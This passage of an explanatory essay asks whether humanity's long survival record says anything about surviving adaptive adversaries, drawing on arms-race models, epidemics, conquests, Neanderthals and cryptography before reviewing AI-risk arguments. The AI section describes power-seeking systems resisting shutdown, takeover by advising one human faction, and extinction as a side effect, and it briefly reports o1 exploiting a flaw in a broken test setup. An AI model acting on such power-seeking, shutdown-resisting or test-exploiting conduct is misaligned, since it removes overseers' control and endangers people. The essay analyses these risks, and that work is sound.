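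| Prey per predator | Gain for prey | Gain for predators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.33% |

With ten prey per predator, selection is three times as strong on the prey as on the predators, as the life–dinner principle predicts, but with a thousand it is about 17 times as strong on the predators. Because prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, McLean and colleagues conclude that the principle holds only when other things are equal, which is rare. They also cite studies of food webs in which traits for catching food typically evolved faster than traits for escaping predators.

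In a second version of the model, predators and prey both evolve their running speed, and the gap between their speeds often settles at a steady value. Predators can become so good that nearly every attack succeeds, but prey never become almost perfectly safe, because predators that hardly ever ate would be under intense pressure to improve.

Falling far behind also makes it harder for prey to catch up. If every predator is much faster than every prey animal, a slightly faster prey animal still gets caught, so selection barely favors the extra speed. The model holds population sizes fixed, so it cannot show whether prey that fall this far behind die out.

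People can prepare without waiting for natural selection, but a society that invested in defence only after suffering losses would be much like prey with a rare predator.

Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways for a race to end. One side may drive the other extinct. One may reach its best possible design and thereby stop the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into an arrangement that neither can improve on by a small change, as flowers and bees have, or the two may cycle indefinitely. In a passage that Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) reproduces, they also suggest that a runaway race might hasten the extinction of the lineage running it, so even winning has risks.

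### Can a shrinking population adapt in time?

A prey population that is losing an arms race can still survive if it adapts before it dies out, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. In 1995 Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt compared how long a declining population takes to become dangerously small with how long natural selection takes to make it grow again.

A simplified version needs only one equation. Suppose a new predator makes a population shrink at a rate of 0.1 a year, and adaptation raises the growth rate by k each year. After t years the growth rate is −0.1 + kt, so the decline stops after 0.1/k years. Adding up the losses until then gives the population's lowest size:

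N₀e^(−0.01/(2k))

One of the giant moa species numbered an estimated 25,000 or so when people reached New Zealand. If a population of that size adapts at a rate k of 0.001, it stops shrinking after 100 years, with 168 animals left. If it adapts half as fast, at 0.0005, it shrinks for 200 years until about one animal is left, and the species goes extinct.

Now let the predator improve as well, taking back c of the prey's gain each year. The formula is the same with k − c in place of k:

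| Prey's improvement (k) | Attacker's improvement (c) | Decline stops after | Lowest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 100 years | 168 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 200 years | About 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Never | None |

An attacker can wipe out its prey even if it improves only half as fast as they do. When c reaches k, there is no rescue, and the population falls from 25,000 animals to one in about a century, however much each animal has improved.

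A passive hazard has a c of zero. A climate that kept getting drier would also reduce the prey's gains, but it would not dry out faster when the prey learned to find water. This may help explain why large mammals fared best in Africa, where human hunters were weak at first and improved slowly.

The formula also shows how much a larger population helps. For at least 100 animals to survive, a population of 25,000 needs a net improvement of about 0.0009 a year, while a population of eight billion needs about 0.0003. The second population is 320,000 times as large, but it still needs to improve about a third as fast.

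The initial rate of decline matters more. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 a year quadruples the exponent. With a k of 0.001, a population of eight billion would then fall to about 16 people.

Real populations do not improve at a steady pace. Selection can run out of useful variation, and a very small population can die out by chance before it recovers. Both problems make rescue less likely than the formula implies. More food for each survivor could offset some of this.

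### Attackers that need their victims

A predator that eats only one kind of prey depends on that prey's survival. In the standard equations for predators and prey, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, the prey could grow at a rate r if nothing hunted them. Each predator kills a fraction a of them a year, so P predators reduce the growth rate by aP. The prey decline whenever

aP > r

Suppose a population of birds would grow at a rate of 20% a year without cats, and each cat kills birds at a rate of 1% of the population a year. The birds can withstand up to 20 cats. If there are more, the birds become scarce. If the cats have nothing else to eat, they then starve until there are fewer than 20, and the birds recover.

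But if rabbits feed 50 cats, aP is 0.5 and the bird population shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a year. A thousand birds would be down to one in about 23 years, and the cats would hardly run short of food at any point. This is roughly what happened to the parakeets of Macquarie Island after people introduced rabbits. Moseby and colleagues use "hyperpredation" for the pressure that predators living on a common species put on a rare one.

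*Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* (Seno, 2025) shows which prey survive when several species share a predator. The species that breed most slowly relative to how easily the predator catches them (the lowest r/a) disappear first. A predator can persist on several kinds of prey even when none of them could support it alone. It is most likely to go extinct if it loses the prey that supports the most predators, which need not be the prey it is hunting to extinction.

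Predators' dependence on their prey limits them, but not reliably. Their numbers fall only after the prey are scarce, and by then the prey may be too few to recover. In predator-prey equations, a population can fall to a thousandth of an animal and recover, which no real population can do. Evolution also lacks the foresight to prevent such extinctions, and Solé mentions parasites whose evolution can drive their own hosts extinct.

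Human survival therefore depends heavily on what an adversary lives on. The settlers who killed the last moa had other food. An opponent that needed human workers would weaken itself by killing them, while one that had secured another source of power and labour would not. An adversary that plans ahead could also arrange that source before attacking, whereas cats could not have brought the rabbits to Macquarie Island.

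### Races that biologists have watched

The best-documented race between a new killer and its victims began in 1950, when Australia released myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the laboratory rabbits that caught it. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it, and the most common of these killed roughly 70–95%. Milder strains spread better because mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits, and a rabbit that survives for weeks gives them more chances to pick it up than one that dies in days.

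The rabbits also became more resistant. The virologists Ian Marshall and Frank Fenner caught young wild rabbits near Lake Urana in New South Wales and infected them with a standard strain of the virus. The strain killed about 90% of rabbits whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of those caught at Lake Urana after seven epidemics.

Rabbits thus survived a virus that at first killed nearly every animal it infected, partly because both the rabbits and the virus evolved. But it also helped that there were hundreds of millions of rabbits, that they bred fast, and that the virus needed living rabbits to spread. The virus also did not keep getting milder. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that strains collected in the 1990s could kill laboratory rabbits through a collapse of the immune system, a form of the disease earlier strains had not caused.

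Laboratory races can run for far more generations. In a 2002 study, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey grew a bacterium and one of its viruses together for about 400 bacterial generations. The bacteria came to resist a wider range of viruses, the viruses came to infect a wider range of bacteria, and neither eliminated the other. Cultures that began with identical bacteria and viruses followed different paths, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting one race from another.

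Other arms races are cyclical. Solé describes a bacterium that infects water fleas and adapts to whichever type of flea is common. Rare types then do better, become common and lose their advantage. Both species survive without making lasting progress.

Frozen Evolution's *Coevolution often resembles an arms race* describes how rough-skinned newts on the Pacific coast of North America carry tetrodotoxin, a powerful nerve poison, and how common garter snakes have evolved resistance to it. Charles Hanifin and colleagues compared the newts' toxicity with the snakes' resistance across the region in 2008. In more than a third of the places they sampled, the snakes were so far ahead that even very poisonous newts could not harm them, and the arms race had effectively stopped.

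Here the predators' lives were at stake, because a snake without resistance could die from eating a newt. McLean and colleagues cite an argument that predators and prey may hardly drive each other's evolution unless the prey are dangerous. Being dangerous can deter an attacker, but it also puts strong pressure on the attacker to improve. The newts lost several of these local races.

All these races have survivors on both sides, which is partly why biologists can study them. A race that ended quickly in extinction, like the one between moa and people, leaves only remains to study. The examples show that stalemates happen and how they come about, but they provide little evidence of how common stalemates are.

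### Whose cycle is faster?

People can alter a defence within years, sometimes within days, while a slow-breeding animal may need centuries to evolve one. This is a large part of why humans win most contests with other animals. Moseby and colleagues note that poisoning and trapping leave behind the predators that are hardest to poison or trap, so a method works less well over time, but the people running the campaign can switch to another method as this happens.

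When an opponent also learns, survival depends on how fast people improve relative to it. Suppose people complete one round of improvement a year, and each round adds 0.001 to their growth rate. An attacker that makes an improvement one-tenth as large every month subtracts 0.0012 a year, so people's growth rate keeps falling and adaptation doesn't rescue them. The Go program KataGo was in a similar position, because new attackers kept finding ways to beat it after it was retrained.

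A shorter cycle does not guarantee victory. In McLean and colleagues' model, either side can end up ahead regardless of which has shorter generations, because numbers and hunger also matter. Some fast learners can only make small changes to one approach (a population of rabbits, for example, cannot decide to leave Australia), and they may lose to a slower learner that abandons the approach altogether.

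The speed of the attack itself may matter most. Suppose an adversary begins by halving the human population every year, and people steadily improve their defences until the decline stops. Starting from eight billion, they would have about 41 years to stop it before fewer than 5,000 people were left. Human institutions have often changed radically in less time.

If the population halved every week, the same calculation would give 41 weeks. That might be enough time for several rounds of improvement, provided that the people making them were still alive and able to work together. An attack that killed nearly all its victims before anyone noticed would leave no time for any, so survival would depend on the protection already in place.

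## What does humanity's record against living enemies add?

Besides droughts and eruptions, humans have survived plagues, which evolve, and wars against enemies who plan. People who rely on humanity's survival record can therefore object that humans are not naive prey, because they have been in arms races for as long as they have existed.

This objection has merit, since an epidemic or an invasion is much more like an intelligent adversary than a drought is. But pathogens do not aim to kill everyone, conquerors rarely wanted to, and the most capable enemies in the record were other humans.

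### Why epidemics leave survivors

The epidemics that followed 1492 did more damage in the Americas than the Black Death had done in Europe. In a 2019 review of published estimates, Alexander Koch and colleagues put the population of the Americas at about 60 million in 1492 and about six million a century later. War, forced labour and hunger also contributed to the losses.

An epidemic usually runs short of people to infect before it reaches everyone. Suppose that each infected person would pass a disease to R others if nobody were immune. As people die or become immune, each case causes fewer new ones, and the epidemic shrinks once that number falls below one. In the simplest standard model, the share of people who are never infected, s, satisfies

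s = e^(−R(1 − s))

| R | Share never infected | Number out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 (roughly smallpox) | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 360,000 |

In this model, even a disease that spread like smallpox and killed everyone it infected would leave 56 million people alive. The model assumes that people mix evenly and meet fewer others as the population thins. If the survivors crowded together and kept their usual number of contacts, such a disease could keep spreading until hardly anyone was left. Real people tend to avoid the sick instead.

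Few diseases kill nearly everyone they infect. Smallpox killed about 30%, partly because people's immune systems differ. A disease that kills too fast also has less time to spread, which is one reason milder strains of myxoma virus became dominant among Australia's rabbits.

Someone designing a pathogen could try to get around these limits, for example by releasing it in many places at once, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude biological warfare from their bound on the extinction rate.

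### Diseases that destroyed whole species

Disease rarely causes extinction. Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty reported in 2006 that it had contributed to fewer than 4% of known plant and animal extinctions since 1500.

The worst exception is the chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of at least 501 species and presumed 90 of them extinct. Other biologists replied that they could not reproduce those figures from the evidence, but few doubt the fungus has done great harm.

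The fungus can destroy a species because it does not depend on any one host. American bullfrogs often carry it without falling ill, so a rare frog species can keep catching it from more common ones until its last member dies. Something similar probably happened on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Black rats arrived there by ship in 1899, and two native rat species disappeared within about a decade. DNA from museum specimens suggests that the black rats brought a blood parasite with them. Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed such cases in 2005 and found that the most common explanations were a small population and other hosts that kept the disease going.

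Humans share many diseases with animals, but the human population is enormous and people can isolate themselves. An adversary that did not need people would be more like the fungus than like smallpox, so humanity's record against its own diseases is a weak guide to how people would fare against such an adversary.

The record may not even be a good guide to future natural diseases. David Manheim argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than history suggests. Populations are now much larger and better connected than those that faced past plagues. But modern medicine and sanitation reduce the danger, so Manheim's doubts are a reason for a wider range of estimates, not necessarily for higher ones.

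### Societies that fell to invaders

Societies that coped with bad weather for centuries have often fallen to invaders within a few years. The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, in about 1500. The islands were too cold for their ancestors' crops, but the Moriori lived there for more than three centuries by fishing, hunting seals and gathering plants. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship. The Moriori had long outlawed killing and decided not to fight. The Māori killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Only 101 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori alive in 1835 remained in 1862, though the Moriori have descendants today.

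In *Cortes, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three larger conquests to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a very large region quickly.

| Leader | European force | Target | Local conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men on landing in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Resentful subject peoples, then smallpox | The capital fell in 1521 |
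| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Civil war and an epidemic | Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Rivalries between local rulers, but no plague | Portugal held many of the ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo doubts that the invaders' better weapons were enough and suggests that experience also mattered. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken an emperor hostage and ruled through him. The Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century. The people the invaders attacked had never met such opponents and often misjudged them.

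If Kokotajlo is right, people who have fought a particular kind of enemy do better against it, which supports the objection that humans are not naive. But the Aztecs and Incas had built their empires by conquering their neighbours, and that experience did not prepare them for the Spanish.

Many historians give disease a larger role than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled from it, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso won without it. Kokotajlo said in a later talk, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading some history books had not changed this opinion much. The reply is weaker for Peru. Many historians think that a European disease killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro's campaign. The emperor's sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

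Historians also stress the role of local allies. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the conquistadors were not exceptional men, and that disease, steel weapons and divisions among native peoples explain most of their success. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so the Spaniards were at most roughly 1% of the attackers. The war was largely between Mexican peoples, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies who had won it for them.

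Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial and thinks this makes the precedent more worrying, because an AI system could likewise win by advising one group of people in a conflict with another. This could lead to humanity losing control of the future rather than to extinction.

Disease affected Afonso's case the least, but his case is also the weakest evidence, because he wanted ports and had no plan to conquer the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

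Some defenders learned quickly. The Inca ruler Manco, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. The Mapuche of southern Chile did much better. They adopted horses, drove the Spanish out of most of their territory around 1600, and stayed independent until the 1880s. They had no capital or emperor, so the Spanish could not defeat them by capturing one city or one person. Dispersal, which helps people survive eruptions, also helped the Mapuche survive an enemy that could plan.

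### Why the species survived its wars

Many societies collapsed under these conquests, but the survival of the species was hardly at risk, because the attackers were human too. If the Spanish had killed every person in Mexico, humanity would still have survived, and its survival record would be just as long. Thousands of years of warfare are therefore almost no evidence that humans would survive a nonhuman enemy.

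Conquerors also usually wanted something from the people they defeated. The Spanish crown granted colonists the right to demand labour and tribute from particular communities, so the colonists lost income when people in those communities died.

That protection lasted only while the colonists had no substitute. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the native population collapsed within a few decades of Columbus's arrival, and the colonists imported enslaved Africans to work in their place. Settlers who wanted land had even less reason to keep its inhabitants alive. An adversary that needed neither labour nor tribute from humans would have the same incentives as those settlers and, unlike them, would not be human.

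### Neanderthals

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is the nearest thing to a test between human species. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago and survived several glacial cycles. Modern humans reached north-western Europe about 47,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

If Neanderthals had applied Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method when *Homo sapiens* arrived, they would have had 383,000 years of survival to go on. At a relative likelihood of one in ten, their upper bound on extinction risk would have been 1 in 166,000 a year, or about 4% over the next 7,000 years. The Neanderthals died out even though this bound is tighter than the same bound for *Homo sapiens*.

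Cold alone is a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from archaeological sites with mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child. During a harsh glacial period, Neanderthals seem to have retreated towards south-western France. Nearly all the later ones belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago and spread from Spain to the Caucasus. They had recovered from this severe crisis before their effective population, a measure of how many individuals were breeding, fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. These dates are approximate, and mitochondrial DNA is only a small part of the genome.

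The archaeologist Ariane Burke also thinks climate alone cannot explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, because they had survived earlier glacial periods. According to SciTechDaily, Burke's 2026 study points to a mixture of unstable climate, population pressure and social structure that differed between regions.

It is less clear whether modern humans had to outcompete Neanderthals. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated how the two groups spread and interacted as the climate changed. Rapid climate swings mattered in some places, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

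Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, left modern humans out altogether. They gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 for 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone threatened only the groups of 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that small populations have in finding mates and helpers, were much more dangerous. The researchers assumed that the share of women giving birth each year depends on the population N and the strength of the effect A:

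0.33 × N / (N + A)

With no Allee effect, women give birth once every three years on average. In a population of 1,000, an Allee effect of A = 301 lengthens that interval to four years. The population then died out in all ten simulations, although many hunter-gatherers today have birth intervals that long.

*Living on the edge* (2019), another modelling study, found that a slight fall in the fertility of younger women could have driven Neanderthals extinct within 4,000 to 10,000 years. But the researchers excluded combinations of births, deaths and migration that made extinction very unlikely, because Neanderthals did go extinct. A model built this way can show how Neanderthals might have died out without competitors, but not how likely that was.

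Neither model explains the timing very well, since Neanderthal populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can last a long time before chance events drive it extinct. They add that modern humans may have hastened the extinction just by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from each other. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) reports that Neanderthal numbers fell while the area of suitable land held steady or grew. It describes direct confrontations between the two species as unsubstantiated, but suggests that the mere presence of modern humans might have kept Neanderthals from the best land.

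Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied DNA from 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, which counts against slow genetic decline as the main cause of their extinction. The Belgian groups also seem to have been fairly well connected, so isolation may have been less of a problem there than Vaesen and colleagues' explanation requires.

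Interbreeding may also explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) proposes that modern humans gradually absorbed them through repeated small immigrations. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues point out that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans known from Eurasia before 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations. If absorption did happen, the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. The anthropologist Chris Stringer suggests in BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* that Neanderthal groups were losing fertile members to *Homo sapiens* and getting none back.

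Modern humans probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Neanderthals had lasted so long and then disappeared just after modern humans arrived. Modern humans need not have been hostile or much more intelligent. But the case is a weak precedent for an attack on humanity today, because there are far more people now. The highest estimate of the Neanderthal population that Vaesen and colleagues cite is 70,000, and today's human population is more than 100,000 times that.

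The Neanderthals had also met modern humans before. Their genomes contain traces of much older interbreeding, and modern humans may have reached the Middle East more than 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals survived for a very long time after those early encounters, but they did not survive the later, larger migration.

### Does surviving weak opponents help against strong ones?

Suppose nobody knows how strong a defence is, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An attacker succeeds if it is stronger than the defence. When the defence withstands an attacker of strength 60, its own strength must be at least 60, and its chances against stronger attackers improve:

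| Strength of the next attacker | Chance of holding before the test | Chance of holding after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 100% |
| 80 | 20% | 50% |
| 95 | 5% | 12.5% |

A thousand more attackers of strength 60 would not change the last column. In practice luck plays some part, so repeated attacks add information, but the strength of the best attacker so far matters much more than the number of attacks.

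By this measure, the record against living enemies is more useful than the record against volcanoes. Humans have dealt with opponents who lie, spy, break treaties and wait for a good moment, so many people would be ready for a new adversary that relied on familiar tricks. But even the strongest of these opponents had human brains and needed food and sleep. The record therefore supports some confidence about surviving adversaries of roughly human ability, but much less about surviving far more capable ones.

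### Cryptography and a stronger attacker

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, openly relies on this kind of evidence. Nobody has proved that the most widely used methods are secure. Instead, cryptographers publish a method, experts try to break it, and people come to trust it if the experts keep failing.

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain methods that internet security relies on. These flaws had always been there. The companies did not name the affected methods and are not publishing how they found the flaws. They wrote that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

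Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to those newer standards. The agency warned, in a notice quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A defence that holds today can therefore fail to protect today's secrets from a stronger attacker later.

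AI had already publicly improved on cryptographic attacks devised by humans. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results its researchers reached with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer method of signing digital messages, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

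The December finding illustrates how a long run of failed attacks can reflect the limits of the attackers. Until the companies release more details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or how hard people had tried to find them. A broken cipher, like a fooled image classifier, is also a poor model of extinction, because a single flaw can be enough to defeat either.

The same episode also partly supports people who trust humanity's ability to cope. Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for weaknesses so that defenders would have time to act, and both companies plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Because those standards rely on different mathematics, a single discovery did not defeat every method. Where a failed test would not kill anyone, people can test other defences in the same way, by attacking them with the most capable systems they control before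 an enemy has anything as good.

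## Do AI systems resemble hazards or adversaries?

How relevant humanity's survival record is to AI depends mainly on whether AI systems can choose their targets, respond to defences, and keep going without people. A volcano has only the last of these properties, while an army has only the first two, because it consists of people. A system with all three would be more dangerous than either.

Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these properties future systems will have. Some expect an opponent that resists control, and others expect vast industrial projects that kill people without targeting them. A third group expects tools that people can manage much like other machines. Researchers at RAND instead asked what an AI would need in order to cause extinction.

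### An opponent that resists being contained

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares an AI system that has escaped control with nuclear contamination. He writes that contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking AI would try to defeat their efforts. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves, but they cannot plan.

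Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so an AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire them even if it hates no one. Carlsmith limits this argument to systems with three features. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand what they would gain from power over people.

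A thermostat has none of these features. MuZero, a program that learns to play board and video games, does plan, but only within the game. To meet the last condition, a system would have to understand the consequences of trying to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person does, and use that understanding in its plans. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, this kind of awareness, or both.

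Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still seem worth using | 40% |
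| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled but keeps the original figures for the rest would also get about 10%. These are estimates of the chance that humanity loses control, which people could survive.

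Carlsmith accepts that greater intelligence does not guarantee control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided what happens to mice. People will also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI companies grow their systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its tasks, and nobody writes its goals directly. Training on hard tasks rewards persistence, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly. But the goals it pursues may differ greatly from those its makers intended, just as humans evolved a taste for sweet food and then invented sweeteners with no calories.

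One example is o1, an OpenAI model that was given a broken hacking exercise in 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used a flaw in the test setup to get the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a much more capable AI to a chess game against a top program. An amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can describe the attack. But a chess game starts with equal pieces, while people would start with control of the power stations and the computers the AI runs on. The world's top Go player beat KataGo when given a head start of only two stones, so the starting position can matter a great deal.

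Anyone as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares must be very confident about every step. Even if each of Carlsmith's six premises had a probability of 95%, the probability that all six are true would be only 74%. Yudkowsky has long warned that this kind of multiplication can mislead, because people rarely give any step a probability near 100% and forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome.

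### Dying because people are in the way

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could kill people without being hostile to them. A company that drains a marsh to build houses doesn't hate the frogs, but they die anyway, including those that hide well or never bother anyone.

Living in a remote place or posing no threat would therefore not protect people, although some of the tournament's forecasters thought it would.

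A project indifferent to people could become deadly through its waste heat. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. In the simplest physical model, the planet's absolute temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the heat it gives off. Extra heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would then warm the planet by about 6°C, and extra heat equal to all of it would warm the planet by about 48°C.

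| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 6°C of warming | Years until 48°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the recent rate | 320 | 440 |
| 10% | 67 | 91 |
| 30% | 24 | 33 |

These figures assume the energy comes from reactors or fuel on Earth. Solar panels would add much less heat but would need land.

Even at 30% growth, people would have decades to notice the growth and shut down the plants, and they would fail only if something stopped them. So the side-effect argument still depends on the AI acting as an adversary towards anyone who tries to halt its project, even if it ignores everyone else.

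It also requires the AI to care so little about people that it would not spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping them alive. The main reason to doubt this is Redwood Research's estimate that preserving the Earth would take very few resources.

People might also fail to stop the project because they depended on it. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes a sudden "rogue AI" event from gradual disempowerment. In the gradual version, companies and governments hand more and more work and decisions to AI because they would fall behind if they didn't. Eventually these institutions no longer need most people and have little reason to look after them. Competition between people keeps the project going, so no AI system has to fight anyone for this to happen. But the process is slow, and people could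 agree to stop it at any stage before they had lost their influence.

### A technology under human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is like a new species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small.

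Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger comes from power, meaning what a system can do to the world, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power. People decide whether a system can spend money, run machinery or send messages. They can also limit its access, monitor it, audit it and cut it off automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company would normally want a system to work reliably on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, which gives people many chances to find problems.

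If this is right, the history of aviation or industrial accidents is a better guide to AI than eruptions or predators. People made aeroplanes much safer by investigating crashes. That method works as long as failures are small enough to recover from and systems that behave well in small tests also behave well when the stakes are higher. It also requires that past failures don't lead later systems to hide their faults, which is true of aeroplanes.

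In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AI systems would have the kind of goals that Carlsmith's argument requires. Grace notes that "goal-directed" can describe anything from a system that judges everything by how well it serves one aim to a system with many useful habits that mostly serve the same end. Businesses want systems that get jobs done, which does not require judging everything by one aim. A system's goals might also cover only the next few hours, and taking over the world would be a poor way to achieve such short-term goals.

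Grace also points out that some arguments about AI seem to apply to companies. A large company can do things no individual can and pursues aims that don't match everyone else's, but companies have not wiped out humanity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because companies consist of people and sell to people, so they would lose if everyone died, like the colonists who depended on native labour.

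Soares replied to this kind of doubt in a 2023 essay, arguing that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things, as judged by behaviour. Long tasks bring surprises, so a system that can build a business or run a research project has to notice when its plan has failed and find another way to the same end. From outside, this looks very much like wanting the result.

The reply is persuasive about behaviour within a task, but a system that tries everything to finish a task may have no goals beyond it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a more demanding definition, under which a goal-directed system pursues its goals consistently over long periods, so a system that persists for an hour might not meet it.

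### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND tested the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widespread for AI to wipe out. Proving it would have required ruling out every possible attack, so the team looked for a case that might refute it, considering nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. For pathogens and climate, the team judged that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but could not show that it was impossible. The study therefore did not confirm its hypothesis, but it found no case that clearly refuted it. This result is more telling because Vermeer began as a sceptic. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

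The team then concluded that, to succeed, an AI would need all four of the conditions described earlier: the goal, control of the physical systems, the ability to persuade and deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human help.

RAND's four conditions for extinction are probably not independent, because a capable system that had the goal of causing extinction would work towards the other three. If the conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.8%. If the goal still had a 30% chance, but each of the others had an 80% chance once the goal was present, the combined chance would be 15%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that RAND's list is most reassuring if people can block one of the other three conditions even when an AI is trying to meet it.

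The side-effect argument challenges the first condition. RAND found extinction implausible unless an actor intended it, but it studied only three kinds of threat. An economy that heated the planet through decades of uncontrolled growth could cause extinction without anyone intending it.

According to the study, an attempt to cause human extinction would also probably take long enough for people to notice and respond. As the Existential Risk Observatory objected, that time helps only while people are still in control.

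Vermeer recommends investing in AI safety research, reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful warming gases and improving disease surveillance. The last three would be worth doing even if no AI ever became hostile. Vermeer does not conclude that people should stop developing AI.

### What AI models did in 2026

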